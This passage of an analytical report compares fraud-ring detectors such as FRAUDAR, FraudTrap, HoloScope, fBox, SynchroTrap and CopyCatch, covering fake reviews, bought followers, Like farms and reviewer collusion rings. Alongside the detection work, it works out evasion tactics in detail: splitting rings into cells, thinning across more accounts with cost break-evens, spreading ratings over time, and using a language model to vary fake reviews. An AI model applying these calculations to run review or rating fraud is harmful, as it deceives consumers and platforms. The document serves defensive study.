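| Control group with similar follower counts | 25% |
| Random control group | 12% |

Among the sampled followers, 41 percent had posted tweets advertising one of two services that sell followers, while such tweets were very rare in the control groups. FRAUDAR had clearly found a centre of the follower trade, and most of these accounts had survived on Twitter for seven years. The researchers counted these tweets separately from the judgements in the table, so some of the followers outside the 57 percent may also have advertised the services. Among followers whose accounts were still open to view, 62 percent had advertised them. The rest may include innocent people, whom a platform would punish by suspending the whole block. The test also does not show how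 many other rings FRAUDAR missed.

### Comparing targets with each other

*FraudTrap* (Ban, Huang and colleagues, 2018) measures how similar two targets' lists of raters are by dividing the number of accounts that rated both targets by the number that rated at least one. In the running example, the same 20 accounts rated every target, so the similarity between any two is 20/20, or 1. Camouflage can't change this similarity because it adds no accounts to either list.

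FraudTrap then sorts the targets into groups. Each target starts with its own label and repeatedly switches to the label that is strongest among its neighbours, the targets with which it shares raters. Ban and colleagues found that if a label's strength is the sum of the target's similarities to all neighbours with that label, many weak links created by camouflage can outweigh a few strong ones. They also found that if each target takes the label of its single most similar neighbour, the ring breaks into pieces. FraudTrap therefore measures a label's strength by adding up the target's three highest similarities to neighbours with that label.

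In a test with 50 ring targets and 20 camouflage ratings per account, this rule kept the ring in one group and achieved an AUC of 0.998. Summing all the similarities gave an AUC of 0.761. Following only the most similar neighbour gave 0.991 but split the ring into 10 groups.

FraudTrap can also find rings whose members each rate only a few of the targets. Ban and colleagues planted a ring of 200 accounts that each reviewed about 5 of 50 targets. FraudTrap reached an F-measure of 0.97, while FRAUDAR's accuracy had already fallen considerably. (The paper gives this ring's edge density as 0.006, but its description of the test implies 0.1 by this report's definition.) Across six sets of Amazon reviews with planted rings, FraudTrap's AUC for fake accounts ranged from 0.86 to 1, and FRAUDAR's ranged from 0.72 to 0.90.

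FraudTrap's advantage over FRAUDAR nearly disappeared on Yelp data with labeled fake reviews, where the task was to find restaurants with more than 40 fake reviews. In three sets of reviews, FraudTrap scored 0.99, 0.86 and 0.78, and FRAUDAR scored 0.99, 0.85 and 0.75. Planted rings follow the researchers' idea of how fraudsters behave, so the Yelp results are probably a better guide to how much the two methods differ in practice.

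### HoloScope's contrast score

Liu and colleagues object that FRAUDAR fixes each target's weight in advance. A popular target's ratings all lose weight, including any from a ring. In HoloScope, the weight depends on which raters are under suspicion. For each candidate group of raters, a target gets a weight of

b<sup>α − 1</sup>

where α is the group's share of the target's ratings and b is a constant, 32 in their experiments. A target that only the group has rated gets a weight of 1. If the group posted half the target's ratings, the weight is 0.18, and if it posted a tenth, the weight is 0.044. HoloScope multiplies the group's ratings by these weights, adds them up and divides by the number of raters plus the total weight of the targets.

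This works well against the film fans, who wrote only 5 percent of each film's reviews. The scores below come from applying the three papers' formulas to the running example, assuming that a target's honest raters share no other targets. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Group | FRAUDAR | FraudTrap | HoloScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ring alone | 2.07 | 200 | 6.67 |
| The ring with 90 camouflage ratings per member, on products nobody else rated | 2.07 | 200 | 1.09 |
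| The ring when each target also has 180 honest ratings | 1.25 | 10.5 | 0.43 |
| The 50 film fans | 3.62 | 64 | 1.79 |

FraudTrap and HoloScope correctly rank the ring as more suspicious than the fans, while FRAUDAR ranks the fans higher. But once each target has 180 honest ratings, the ring falls below the fans in every column. The ring's FRAUDAR score drops by 40 percent and its other two scores by about 95 percent. All three methods use a target's other ratings as evidence of innocent popularity, so a ring can benefit when its customers really are popular. The ring's plain density score stays at 6.67 however many honest ratings the targets have, but the fans' score is nearly four times as high.

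HoloScope's score is also not camouflage-resistant in Hooi's formal sense, because an obscure product that only a ring member has rated gets the full weight of 1. Liu and colleagues argue that camouflage targets get very low weights, which is true of bestsellers with thousands of other raters but not of these obscure products. FRAUDAR can leave such products out of the block because it chooses raters and targets separately, whereas HoloScope chooses only the raters and counts everything they rated.

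In Liu and colleagues' experiments, HoloScope did better than its competitors. They planted rings that gave 200 fake ratings to each of 200 products and varied the number of fake accounts from 200 to 20,000. On the BeerAdvocate data, HoloScope kept an F-measure above 0.8 until the density fell to about 0.025, at 8,000 accounts. This version of HoloScope also considers star ratings and the timing of reviews, so the result can't be credited to the contrast score alone. The test also suited the contrast score, because the chosen products had no more than 100 earlier ratings, which meant at least two-thirds of their ratings were fake.

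### Work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still developing density searches for fraud detection, and the *Dupin* (2025) framework runs them in parallel on massive graphs. Others have returned to looking for blocks that are almost full. *On the Efficient Discovery of Maximum $k$-Defective Biclique* (2025) searches for blocks with at most *k* ratings missing. Camouflage and honest ratings cannot hide such a block because they don't remove any ratings from inside it.

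The paper tests this approach on about 600,000 Amazon reviews of appliances, plus a planted ring of 500 accounts and 500 products with 10,000 fake reviews and 10,000 camouflage reviews. The method treated every account and product in the top 2,000 nearly full blocks as fake, and achieved a higher F-measure than FRAUDAR. The planted ring was only 4 percent full, so the search must have found it in many small pieces. FRAUDAR's accuracy also depended on how many blocks the researchers told it to return, which a real platform would have to guess.

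A score that resists camouflage is useful only if the search can still find the block. FRAUDAR processes the whole graph, but a platform may want to start from one suspicious account and examine only its surroundings. *Constant-Factor Local Approximation for Bipartite Densest Subgraph* (2026) studies such local searches. One of its examples is a full block with *k* raters and *k* targets, where each of them also has D links to the outside. The density that the search is guaranteed to find is proportional to

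k / (1 + log<sub>2</sub>((k + D)/k))

The guarantee weakens as D grows, although the block doesn't change. With 20 nodes on each side and 90 outside links per node, the guarantee is about 3.5 times weaker than with no outside links. A constant-factor guarantee, as in the paper's title, would not weaken as D grows.

### When the raters are also the targets

FRAUDAR needs little change to work on a closed ring, because the proof that it achieves at least half the best possible score holds for any graph. In a ring of 20 agents who all rate each other, each member receives 19 ratings. Each rating weighs 1/log(24), or 0.315, so the ring scores 380 × 0.315 / 20 = 5.98 in a one-sided graph. The score stays the same if each member also rates 90 outsiders.

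This depends on counting only the ratings that an agent receives. If the score also counted the ratings an agent gives, camouflage could lower it. The ring's score would start at 5.05 and drop to 3.89 after 90 camouflage ratings per member.

The assumption that targets can't easily get honest ratings is also weaker for a closed ring. A product can't do anything to earn them, so a ring that promotes products has to find customers who already have them. Members of a closed ring can do good work for outsiders, or give them high ratings in the hope that they return the favour. The malicious users in the file-sharing simulations earned trust in a similar way, by supplying real files. Good work takes effort, but its benefits may make up for that. If each member collected 180 honest ratings, the ring's score would fall from 5.98 to 3.57.

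## Smaller cells and larger pools of accounts

A camouflage-resistant score still depends on how many ratings the ring's targets receive and how many accounts post them, both of which the ring controls. The ring can split into cells that each serve only a few of the customers, or spread the same ratings over a larger pool of accounts. Either change makes the block of ratings less dense, but splitting into cells reduces the ring's influence, and using a larger pool means it needs more accounts.

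### Splitting the ring

Suppose the 20 raters and 10 targets of the running example divide into five cells, each with 4 raters and 2 targets, and nobody rates a target in another cell. Each cell has 8 ratings and 6 members, so it scores 8/6, or 1.33, compared with 6.67 for the undivided ring. Looking for a larger group doesn't help the platform, because the five cells together also score 40/30, or 1.33. But each target now gets only 4 of the 20 ratings its owner paid for.

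The same exchange applies to any number of equal cells. With *m* raters, *n* targets and *c* cells, each cell scores

(*m*/*c* × *n*/*c*) / (*m*/*c* + *n*/*c*) = (1/*c*) × *mn*/(*m* + *n*)

so the score and the number of ratings per target both shrink by a factor of *c*. For a restaurant whose 20 honest ratings average 3.5 stars, 20 five-star ratings raise the average to 4.25, while 4 raise it only to 3.75.

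Every cell is still completely full, but so is the block that four friends form by reviewing the same two restaurants.

### Paying for more accounts

A ring that has to deliver all 20 ratings per target needs more accounts instead. If *m* accounts give each of *n* targets *q* ratings, the block scores *nq*/(*m* + *n*). To stay at or below an alarm threshold τ, the ring needs

*m* ≥ *n*(*q*/τ − 1)

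accounts. For the running example with a threshold of 2, this is 10 × (20/2 − 1), or 90 accounts instead of 20.

| Alarm threshold | Accounts needed | Ratings per account | Edge density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.67 | 20 | 10 | 100% |
| 4 | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| 3 | 57 | 3.5 | 35% |
| 2 | 90 | 2.2 | 22% |
| 1 | 190 | 1.1 | 11% |

The ring also has to distribute the work evenly. If 20 of the 90 accounts rated the same three targets, they would form a block that scores 60/23, or 2.61, which is high enough to set off the alarm.

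Whether the extra accounts are worth buying depends on prices. On Dianping, cultivating a three-star account cost $6, and each fake review from one earned $1.50. A customer who orders 20 reviews therefore brings in $30. At a threshold of 4, the ring needs four accounts per customer, which cost $24. At a threshold of 2, it needs nine, which cost $54, so it loses money. The break-even threshold is 3.33. This calculation assumes that the ring can't profitably reuse the accounts for later customers. If it reuses them, the new ratings make the old block denser for as long as the detector keeps counting the old ratings.

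FRAUDAR's weights don't prevent this kind of thinning. Each target still has 20 ratings, so each rating keeps its weight of 0.311, but the ring's weighted score drops from 2.07 to 0.62 when the pool grows to 90 accounts. FRAUDAR's limit on hidden ratings also rises with the number of accounts.

FraudTrap compares targets by the raters they share, which works for longer as the pool of accounts grows. In an example from Ban and colleagues, 100 accounts each rate 30 of 50 targets. Doubling the accounts while keeping the total at 3,000 ratings cuts the proportion of possible ratings that exist from 60 to 30 percent, but every pair of targets still has raters in common. In the 90-account version of the running example, two targets share about 3 of their 20 raters on average. Honest products with so few ratings would seldom share that many.

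With 200 accounts, each account posts one rating, so no two targets share a rater. The graph then contains 10 products with 20 one-time reviewers each. That pattern is normal on a site where the average user writes 1.2 reviews, as in the Amazon sample used to test FRAUDAR.

### How small attacks escape spectral detectors

Spectral detectors, which keep only the strongest patterns in the table of ratings, give a ring much more room. Shah and colleagues calculated how strong a pattern a ring creates when it spreads its work evenly over a larger pool. In the notation used above, the strength is

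*q*√(*n*/*m*)

In the running example, the strength is 14.1 with 20 accounts and 6.67 with 90. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of accounts, so halving it requires increasing the pool from 20 accounts to 80, while 50 are enough to halve the density score. Splitting the ring into five cells reduces the strength to √8, or 2.83.

Most rings wouldn't need to do either. Shah and colleagues computed the 50 strongest patterns in several real graphs to see what attacks would fall below them. In a graph of 29 million Amazon reviews, the fiftieth pattern had a strength of 141.6, so attackers could add 140 reviews to each of 140 products without appearing in any of the 50. The average product had 12.5 reviews. On Twitter, the fiftieth pattern had a strength of 960.1, enough to hide 92,000 fake followers for each of 10 accounts. The fiftieth pattern had a strength of only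 17.5 in a small graph of votes on Wikipedia administrators, but a group of 17 users could still vote together in 17 elections, and 31 percent of the elections had been settled by 17 or fewer votes.

A ring can evade a spectral detector and still have a high density score. On the Amazon graph, if 20 accounts all reviewed the same 1,000 products, the pattern's strength would be 141.4, just under the spectral detector's threshold. The block's density score would be 20,000/1,020, or 19.6, nearly three times that of the running example.

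Shah and colleagues designed fBox to find what spectral detectors miss. It rebuilds the table of ratings using only the strongest patterns and checks how many of each account's links reappear. An honest account that follows celebrities shares those links with millions of others, so the strong patterns reproduce some of them. A small, isolated ring isn't part of any strong pattern, so its links don't reappear. fBox compares accounts with the same number of links and flags those with the poorest reconstruction, for example the lowest 1 percent.

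On the Twitter graph of 41.7 million accounts, this setting flagged about 150,000. Shah and colleagues judged samples of flagged and unflagged accounts by hand and found at least 93 percent of the flagged ones suspicious. The spectral detector SpokEn flagged 8,211 accounts, none of which fBox flagged.

fBox did less well in a second check, for which the researchers looked up suspensions and malware links for 65,743 accounts. It flagged 1,133 of them, and Twitter or Google had caught 347 of those. Shah and colleagues conclude that Twitter had missed the other 70 percent, but this depends on the hand judgements being right. Those judgements were partly based on the graph, because an account with a sparse profile counted as suspicious if it followed more than 20 suspicious accounts. fBox also found only 347 of the 4,025 accounts known to be fraudulent, or 9 percent. That is less of a problem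 if a platform runs fBox alongside other detectors, as its designers intended.

A ring that knows about fBox could have its fake followers follow celebrities, since accounts with many links to popular accounts reconstruct well. Shah and colleagues tested camouflage made of links to random honest accounts. When half of the links were camouflage, fBox still caught over 80 percent of the fake followers and all of their customers. They did not report a test using celebrities as camouflage. They also left out customers who had honest followers, though they expected similar results.

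### Why a closed ring stays dense

More accounts help a ring that sells ratings because they add raters without adding customers. In a closed ring, every new member also wants to be endorsed. If each of *k* members receives *q* endorsements from other members, the ring contains *kq* ratings, and its density score in a one-sided graph is

*kq* / *k* = *q*

whatever its size. Edge density does fall, because it equals *q*/(*k* − 1). With 19 endorsements per member, it is 100 percent for 20 members, 19 percent for 100 and 1.9 percent for 1,000. The density score is 19 in all three cases. Splitting up doesn't help either, since a cell whose members each receive *q* endorsements from inside it also scores *q*.

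A platform that could find the densest group exactly would therefore raise an alarm whenever *q* exceeded its threshold. The greedy search finds a group at least half as dense as the densest, so an alarm is certain once *q* exceeds twice the threshold.

The ring can get around this by adding accounts that endorse members but need no endorsements in return, like the accomplices on eBay, though it is then no longer closed. By the earlier formula for 20 targets, twenty members who want 19 endorsements each would need 170 such accounts to stay at a threshold of 2. These accounts are hard to get at a scientific conference. Jecmen and colleagues point out that creating fake accounts on the usual reviewing platforms is not easy, and that colluders may more often act under their real names.

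Otherwise, the members have to settle for fewer endorsements, but in some settings fewer are enough. A conference paper often has only three reviewers, so a ring can use at most three friendly reviews per paper.

### Loops longer than two

Two reviewers who review each other's papers are the easiest closed ring to spot, and AAAI 2021 tried to prevent such pairs. *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (Leyton-Brown, Mausam and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which matched nearly 10,000 reviewers with over 9,000 submissions. The program gave every possible match a score between 0 and 1, and subtracted a penalty for each pair of reviewers assigned to each other's papers if both had bid positively on them. It could still choose such a pair if the alternatives were bad enough, so the rule was weaker than the outright ban that Jecmen and colleagues describe. Leyton-Brown and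 colleagues did not want a strict ban because qualified reviewers often bid on each other's papers innocently.

The conference also discarded all of a reviewer's bids if at least 40 percent of the positive ones went to papers by a single author. It did the same when two reviewers had bid on each other's papers and those bids made up at least 60 percent of all their positive bids. Both filters work against pairs, but a larger ring could easily pass them. In a ring of 20 reviewers with one paper each, where everyone bids on the other 19 papers, each author receives about 5 percent of any member's bids, and any pair's mutual bids also make up about 5 percent of the pair's total. Leyton-Brown and colleagues also searched the bids by hand and found that the filters had already removed every case they judged problematic, but we don't know how many larger rings went unnoticed.

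Boehmer, Bredereck and Nichterlein (2021) study longer loops in *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible*. In a review cycle, each reviewer reviews a paper by the next, and the last reviews a paper by the first. Using 911 papers submitted to a 2018 machine learning conference, they found that the standard way of assigning reviewers put at least 20 percent of reviewers and papers in cycles of length two, where two people review each other's papers. The standard method only tried to match people with papers they understood, so mutual reviewing is poor evidence of collusion.

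Conferences can also avoid short cycles with little loss of matching quality. Finding an assignment without them is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, but Boehmer and colleagues removed all cycles of up to four reviewers. A fast approximate method lost less than 4 percent of the matching quality, and a slower exact one lost less than 1 percent. Their theoretical guarantee is much weaker. Under their assumptions about a conference with 9,251 submissions, an assignment without mutual pairs always exists, but the same formula would require about 460,000 submissions to guarantee one without cycles of up to three reviewers.

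A large enough ring could get around even a ban on review cycles of up to four members. Suppose the 20 members stand in a circle and each reviews papers by the next three. Six steps around the circle cover at most 18 places, so the shortest review cycle has length seven, yet every member's paper gets three friendly reviews. This arrangement needs only seven members if the conference bars just mutual pairs, and 13 if it bars cycles of up to four. The members can't guarantee it, because their bids only influence the assignment, and they have to trust that someone they never reviewed will help them.

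Paper assignment systems still focus on pairs. *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (2026) again penalizes reviewers who bid on each other's papers.

### Rings among conference bids

To test whether a conference could detect rings from bids and authorship alone, Jecmen and colleagues planted rings in two datasets. One contained real bids from AAMAS 2021, a conference on software agents, with 526 papers and 596 reviewers. It lacked authorship data, so the researchers picked three people at random from each paper's declared conflicts of interest and treated them as its authors. The other dataset combined 2,446 real papers and 2,483 reviewers with synthetic bids.

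They chose colluders at random from the reviewers who had written papers and added bids among them until the ring reached a chosen density. They repeated this 50 times for each combination of ring size and density, and ran several detectors, including FRAUDAR, on the results. They measured success by overlap, the number of colluders a detector finds divided by the number of people who are colluders, flagged, or both. A detector that flags all 10 members of a ring along with 22 innocent reviewers has an overlap of 10/32, or 31 percent.

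That was also the best average result across the two datasets for rings of 10 who bid on all of each other's papers, even though neither dataset contained an honest group of that size with all possible links. The detectors mostly succeeded against larger rings. On the AAMAS data, FRAUDAR performed very well when at least 20 colluders made at least 80 percent of the possible bids on each other's papers, but failed completely against 14 who made all of them.

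The formulas explain much of this. A ring of 10 reviewers with every possible link has a density score of 9. A loose group of 100 honest reviewers with only 15 percent of the possible links scores 14.9, so a search for the highest score selects the honest group over the ring. In the study, this search consistently returned far too many reviewers. Another detector counts how many links a group has beyond one-third of those possible. The ring has 60 extra links by this measure, but a group of 40 reviewers with 40 percent of the possible links has 104.

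Jecmen and colleagues then ran a typical assignment program to see what undetected rings could gain. On the AAMAS data, the program assigned at least one colluder to up to 30 percent of the ring's papers, and 54 percent of the colluders had at least one paper reviewed by another member. On the synthetic data, the figures were 24 and 35 percent. These rings may have been at a disadvantage, because the program favours reviewers whose work resembles the paper, and randomly chosen colluders often work on different subjects. A ring of specialists in one field would probably get more of the assignments it wanted, and it would look more like an honest research community.

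No density search can pick out a ring that is no denser than such communities. When detectors miss a denser ring, the cause is a limitation of the detectors, and better ones might catch rings like the group of 10.

Jecmen and colleagues recommend using data beyond the bids, such as how strongly each reviewer wanted a paper, how closely it matched their earlier work and who had published together. A reviewer who bids eagerly on papers far outside their field is harder to explain than one who bids on everything in it, so the extra data would help more against a mixed ring than against specialists. If it doesn't make detection work, they suggest that conferences focus on limiting what colluders can gain. They also warn against acting on any detector's output without a thorough manual investigation.

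### What reconnects the cells

Cells that share no targets may still share equipment. Ban and colleagues argue that fraudsters have to reuse resources such as phone numbers and devices to make a profit. A platform that records devices can treat all accounts on one phone as a single rater. If the 90 accounts in the larger pool run on nine phones, the graph of phones and targets has 200 ratings and 19 nodes, so it scores 10.5. That is higher than the ring's original 6.67 and far above the 2 it reached by adding 70 accounts.

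Merging accounts like this can also produce false alarms. If 500 customers review a restaurant over its own Wi-Fi and the platform merges them by internet address, that address and the restaurant together score 500/2, or 250. Counting each combination of address and target only once avoids this by lowering the score to 0.5. The ring still scores 90/19, or 4.7, if each phone's accounts together cover all 10 targets.

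The formula for the number of accounts then applies to phones. To get back to a score of 2, the ring needs 90 separate phones, or some way to make a few phones look like 90. The most expensive resource that the platform can detect accounts sharing therefore determines how much the ring must spend to hide.

Text and payments are less dependable links. A ring can have a language model write each review differently. Payments may lead to the organiser who runs all the cells, but a platform usually sees them only if the money passes through its own systems. Organisers on Dianping also recruited reviewers through "leaders", so the person paying a reviewer may not be the one who took the customer's order.

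Past publications can link scientists much as shared phones link accounts. AAAI 2021 built a graph of who had written papers together, and barred people from reviewing anyone with whom they had published in the previous five years or had ever written more than six papers. It also inferred who had supervised whom. Leyton-Brown and colleagues could tolerate mistakes because most papers had many other qualified reviewers, so a wrong guess ruled out one possible match without accusing anyone. Colluders who have never published together are not linked in that graph.

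## Spreading ratings over time

Camouflage, smaller cells and extra accounts all change which accounts rate which targets. A ring can also keep the same targets and change only the dates. If the ring in the running example posts its 200 ratings over a year instead of a weekend, its density score stays at 6.67 because the score ignores dates. Spreading the ratings out does weaken detectors that look for lockstep, which are valuable because they can distinguish a ring from an equally dense honest group.

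### Why ring members act together

SynchroTrap, one of the two best-known lockstep detectors, came out of work at Facebook. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, by its designers Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), shows a week of photo uploads by 450 accounts that advertised diet pills. The accounts switched together among a few internet addresses. Uploads by 450 ordinary accounts were much more scattered in time and came from many more addresses. On Instagram, 1,000 accounts from a larger campaign followed the same users in batches, with quiet periods in between.

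Cao and colleagues cite the cost of computers, as well as customers' deadlines, as a reason for this pattern. Attackers rent or hijack machines that may go offline at any moment, so they run many accounts from a few machines in a short time.

### CopyCatch as a speed limit

To show how CopyCatch's search for lockstep slows a ring down, Beutel and colleagues use example limits of 20 users, five shared Pages and a one-week window for each Page. (Facebook keeps the real settings secret.)

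Suppose a ring has 1,000 accounts and uses as many as it can on every order. All 1,000 can Like the first four Pages at once, because a suspicious group needs five Pages in common. On every later Page, 20 Likes within a week would complete such a group, so the ring can post only 19 a week and would need 53 weeks to fill an order for 1,000. The limit still applies if the ring fills four orders in January and the fifth arrives in July, because each Page has its own window.

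A ring with enough accounts can avoid completing a suspicious group without spreading its Likes over time. Finding the largest number of Likes it can post this way is a version of a problem that the mathematician Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951, and it has no general solution. Beutel and colleagues count this difficulty in CopyCatch's favour, but a ring doesn't need to reach the maximum. If it picks 100 of its 1,000 accounts at random for each Page, any five Pages have on average 1,000 × 0.1<sup>5</sup> = 0.01 accounts in common. The chance that 20 accounts share five Pages is negligible, so the ring could post all 100 Likes for a Page within an hour.

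To check CopyCatch's accuracy at Facebook, Beutel and colleagues investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that it had caught in February 2013. All 22 had produced Likes by deceit. Malicious browser extensions accounted for 13 groups and fake accounts for only five, so many of the accounts probably belonged to real people. Facebook removed some of these users' Likes from the previous month and stopped them from Liking Pages for the next month. The number of users caught per run fell over about three months. Beutel and colleagues interpreted this as a decline in fraud, but the number would also have fallen if colluding users had become better at hiding.

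### How SynchroTrap compares accounts

CopyCatch assumes that a user can Like a Page only once. SynchroTrap also handles actions that an account can repeat, such as logins and photo uploads.

It starts by matching individual actions. Two actions by different accounts match if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other, for example an hour. The object can be a target or the internet address that the accounts used. SynchroTrap then calculates the similarity of two accounts over a longer period, such as a week:

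matched actions / (actions by A + actions by B − matched actions)

Two members of the example ring who rate all 10 targets within an hour of each other have a similarity of 10/(10 + 10 − 10), or 1. If they rate only five of the targets within an hour of each other, their similarity drops to 5/15, or 0.33.

Finally, SynchroTrap links every pair of accounts whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and treats each connected set of accounts as a group. A and C can end up in the same group without resembling each other, as long as both resemble B. This helps catch a ring whose members work in overlapping shifts, but it could also group honest users together. Facebook's security team therefore set a minimum group size of 200, above which almost every account was malicious. The example ring of 20 would be too small to be flagged, however closely its members acted together.

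Matching by internet address can also reconnect a ring's cells, if they post from the same address in the same hour.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, involving more than two million accounts. Security staff checked random samples and confirmed that over 99 percent were malicious. Of the 730,000 accounts it caught posting fake Page Likes, Facebook's other systems had found only about 175,000. These figures don't measure how many campaigns SynchroTrap missed.

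Cao and colleagues also argue that SynchroTrap limits a ring that spreads out its actions, even if it has unlimited accounts. To avoid detection, no account's set of active windows may contain another's. With *w* windows, that allows at most

*w*! / ((*w*/2)!)<sup>2</sup>

accounts per object when *w* is even. The paper's example settings of one-hour windows and a one-week period give *w* = 168, and the limit is then about 2 × 10<sup>49</sup> accounts. A limit that high has no practical effect. What holds a patient ring back is the cost of its accounts and its customers' deadlines.

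### How quickly coincidences disappear

The 20 raters in the running example form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. If each rater rates a target in one of W windows chosen at random, a given pair lands in the same window with probability 1/W, so 190/W pairs coincide on average. Over 10 targets, a given pair coincides 10/W times on average.

| Windows | Coinciding pairs per target | Coincidences per pair over 10 targets | Pairs that coincide on at least 5 targets |
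|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 10 | 190 |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | 118 |
| 5 | 38 | 2 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 19 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 0.1 | almost 0 |

The last column corresponds to a similarity of at least 0.33. With 10 windows, a detector using that threshold would usually find no pairs. SynchroTrap is somewhat stricter than this calculation assumes, because it also matches two actions on either side of a window's boundary. That roughly doubles the chance of a match, so the ring needs about twice as many windows to stay equally well hidden.

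The longer the window, the longer the ring has to wait. A hundred one-hour windows pass in just over four days, while 100 of the one-week windows in the CopyCatch example take almost two years. The members also have to choose their times independently. If they all post during the same two hours every evening, a week contains only 14 usable one-hour windows.

### What delay costs the ring

Posting ratings slowly delays their effect, and honest ratings keep arriving in the meantime. Suppose a restaurant has 20 honest ratings averaging 3.5 stars and receives 10 more each month with the same average. The ring can post its 20 five-star ratings all at once or at a rate of two a month.

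| Months since the start | Average if the ring posts all 20 at once | Average if it posts two a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 3.50 |
| 1 | 4.10 | 3.59 |
| 5 | 3.83 | 3.69 |
| 10 | 3.71 | 3.71 |

Both restaurants end up with the same average, but the one that spread out its fake ratings never gets the early boost. To reach 4.25 after 10 months, it would need 120 fake ratings instead of 20.

The accounts also have to last longer. If the platform closes 5 percent of the ring's accounts each month, for whatever reason, only about 12 of the 20 survive for 10 months. Meanwhile, the accounts can work for other customers, but every additional target that two accounts share gives them another chance to coincide.

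Delay does little harm when the customer wants a lasting reputation, such as a restaurant that expects to be open for years or a fraudster preparing a seller account for later use. It does more harm to a product launch, where early ratings influence the first buyers, and a rating that arrives after a vote has closed is useless. Even a short deadline may leave enough time to hide. A two-day vote contains 48 one-hour windows, so among 20 randomly timed votes, only about four pairs share a window. Honest ratings also cluster around launches and deadlines, which makes shared timing weaker evidence of fraud.

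### A slow seller of Facebook Likes

In 2014, some like farms, which sell Facebook Likes, already offered slow delivery. That March, Ikram, Onwuzurike and colleagues set up 13 empty Facebook Pages for *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017), with a description asking people not to Like them. They ordered Likes for eight of the Pages from four like farms and promoted the other five with Facebook ads.

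Three of the four farms delivered in bursts, and one of them, AuthenticLikes, once supplied more than 700 Likes within four hours. The fourth, BoostLikes, delivered at a steady pace, much like the advertising campaigns. It charged $190 for 1,000 American Likes over 15 days and supplied 621, or 31 cents per Like. The American orders from SocialFormula and AuthenticLikes cost 9 cents and 6 cents per Like. MammothSocials delivered in bursts but cost almost as much per Like as BoostLikes, because it supplied only 317 of the 1,000 Likes.

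A month later, Facebook had closed one BoostLikes account, or about 0.2 percent. The other farms had lost 1 to 3 percent of their accounts. Timing may not explain the difference, because BoostLikes accounts also had more friends and had Liked far fewer Pages, with a median of 63 compared with 1,200 to 1,800 for the other farms. The fast farms still lost few accounts, which suggests that they had little reason to slow down.

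Ikram and colleagues then tested an algorithm that sorts accounts into two groups by the Pages they Liked. It flagged all 523 BoostLikes accounts in the test, but also 588 of 606 ordinary users. For the other farms' orders, between 86 and 98 percent of the flagged accounts were fake. The researchers present this as a weakness of CopyCatch and SynchroTrap, which also group accounts by shared activity, but they lacked the detailed timing data needed to test those systems. They attribute the false alarms to the BoostLikes accounts often Liking popular Pages, so the test is evidence about camouflage rather than slow delivery.

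### Longer windows and more false alarms

A platform can respond to slow rings with longer windows. If the example ring spreads its ratings over 100 days, a one-day window contains 1.9 coinciding pairs per target and a 10-day window contains 19. Under CopyCatch's example limits, a four-week window would restrict the ring to 19 Likes every four weeks, down from 19 a week.

Honest raters also coincide more often in longer windows. If a popular product receives 10,000 ratings spread randomly over a year, about 5,700 pairs of ratings fall in the same hour and about 960,000 in the same week. Two honest customers who both rated the same 10 products that year coincide 0.2 times on average with one-week windows and 0.8 times with one-month windows. With a one-year window they coincide on all 10, so the dates add no information.

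As Cao and colleagues point out, a longer matching window can only increase the similarity of two accounts. The operator can compensate by raising the similarity threshold, but that also lets more rings through. Longer windows also take more computing time because they produce more pairs to compare. Cao and colleagues tested windows from 10 minutes to five hours, so a ring that spread its work over months would have been well outside that range.

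### Adding time to the density score

Dense-block detectors can include dates by using a three-way table, in which each cell stands for a rater, a target and a time slot, such as a day. M-Zoom and its successor D-Cube search for dense blocks in such tables. One score used for D-Cube in *Out-of-Core and Distributed Algorithms for Dense Subtensor Mining* (Shin, Hooi and colleagues, 2018) divides the number of ratings in a block by the average of its rater, target and slot counts. Dividing by the sum of these counts instead gives one-third of that value, which is easier to compare with the density score used so far.

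| When the ring posts its 200 ratings | Score with dates | Score without dates |
|---|---|---|
| All on one day | 200/31 = 6.45 | 6.67 |
| Over 10 days | 200/40 = 5.00 | 6.67 |
| Over 100 days | 200/130 = 1.54 | 6.67 |

Suppose 20 honest friends rate the same 10 restaurants on 100 different days. Without dates, they look exactly like the ring. With dates, they score 1.54, so a platform can tell them apart from a ring that posted all its ratings in one day. But a ring that also takes 100 days gets the same score as the friends. Including dates therefore reduces false alarms about honest groups but lets rings hide by spreading out their ratings. A platform could run both searches, but the one without dates would still flag the friends.

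D-Cube searches much as FRAUDAR does, by removing whatever contributes least. To save time, it removes many raters, targets or slots in one pass, but calculates the score as if it had removed them one by one. After finding a block, it deletes the block's ratings and searches again. Shin and colleagues ran it on 2.6 terabytes of data, about 1,000 times as much as its best competitors could handle.

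Fixed time slots also discard information. Ten consecutive days count the same as ten days scattered over a year, although the first pattern looks much more like a campaign. Liu and colleagues add that popular and obscure products need slots of different lengths, but these methods use one length for all products.

Later systems search for dense blocks as new data arrive. *DenseAlert* (2017) was developed because earlier methods missed small blocks concentrated in a short period. *AugSplicing* (2020) looks for synchronized behaviour in a continuous stream. Detecting bursts faster helps against a ring that posts its ratings quickly, but not against one that posts two a day, because that doesn't produce a burst.

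### Bursts, drops and the time they force on a ring

HoloScope, whose contrast score compares a group's ratings of a target with everyone else's, also tracks how many ratings each target receives over time. It counts the ratings in each time slot, using a slot length that suits the target, and finds the peak. It then draws a straight line from the beginning of the record to the peak and takes the point on the curve farthest from this line as the start of the burst. It repeats the search for smaller bursts and uses a similar method to find the largest drop, since fraudsters usually stop abruptly once they have finished an order. A group looks more suspicious if it posted a large share of the ratings in tall, steep bursts.

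Liu and colleagues calculate how long a ring needs to deliver N ratings to one target without creating an unusually steep burst or drop. Let S<sub>1</sub> be the fastest normal rise, S<sub>2</sub> the fastest normal fall and Δt the length of a slot. The quickest safe schedule is a triangle that rises at S<sub>1</sub> to a peak of *c* ratings per slot and then falls at S<sub>2</sub>. The rise takes *c*/S<sub>1</sub> and the fall takes *c*/S<sub>2</sub>, so the whole campaign lasts

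τ = *c*(1/S<sub>1</sub> + 1/S<sub>2</sub>).

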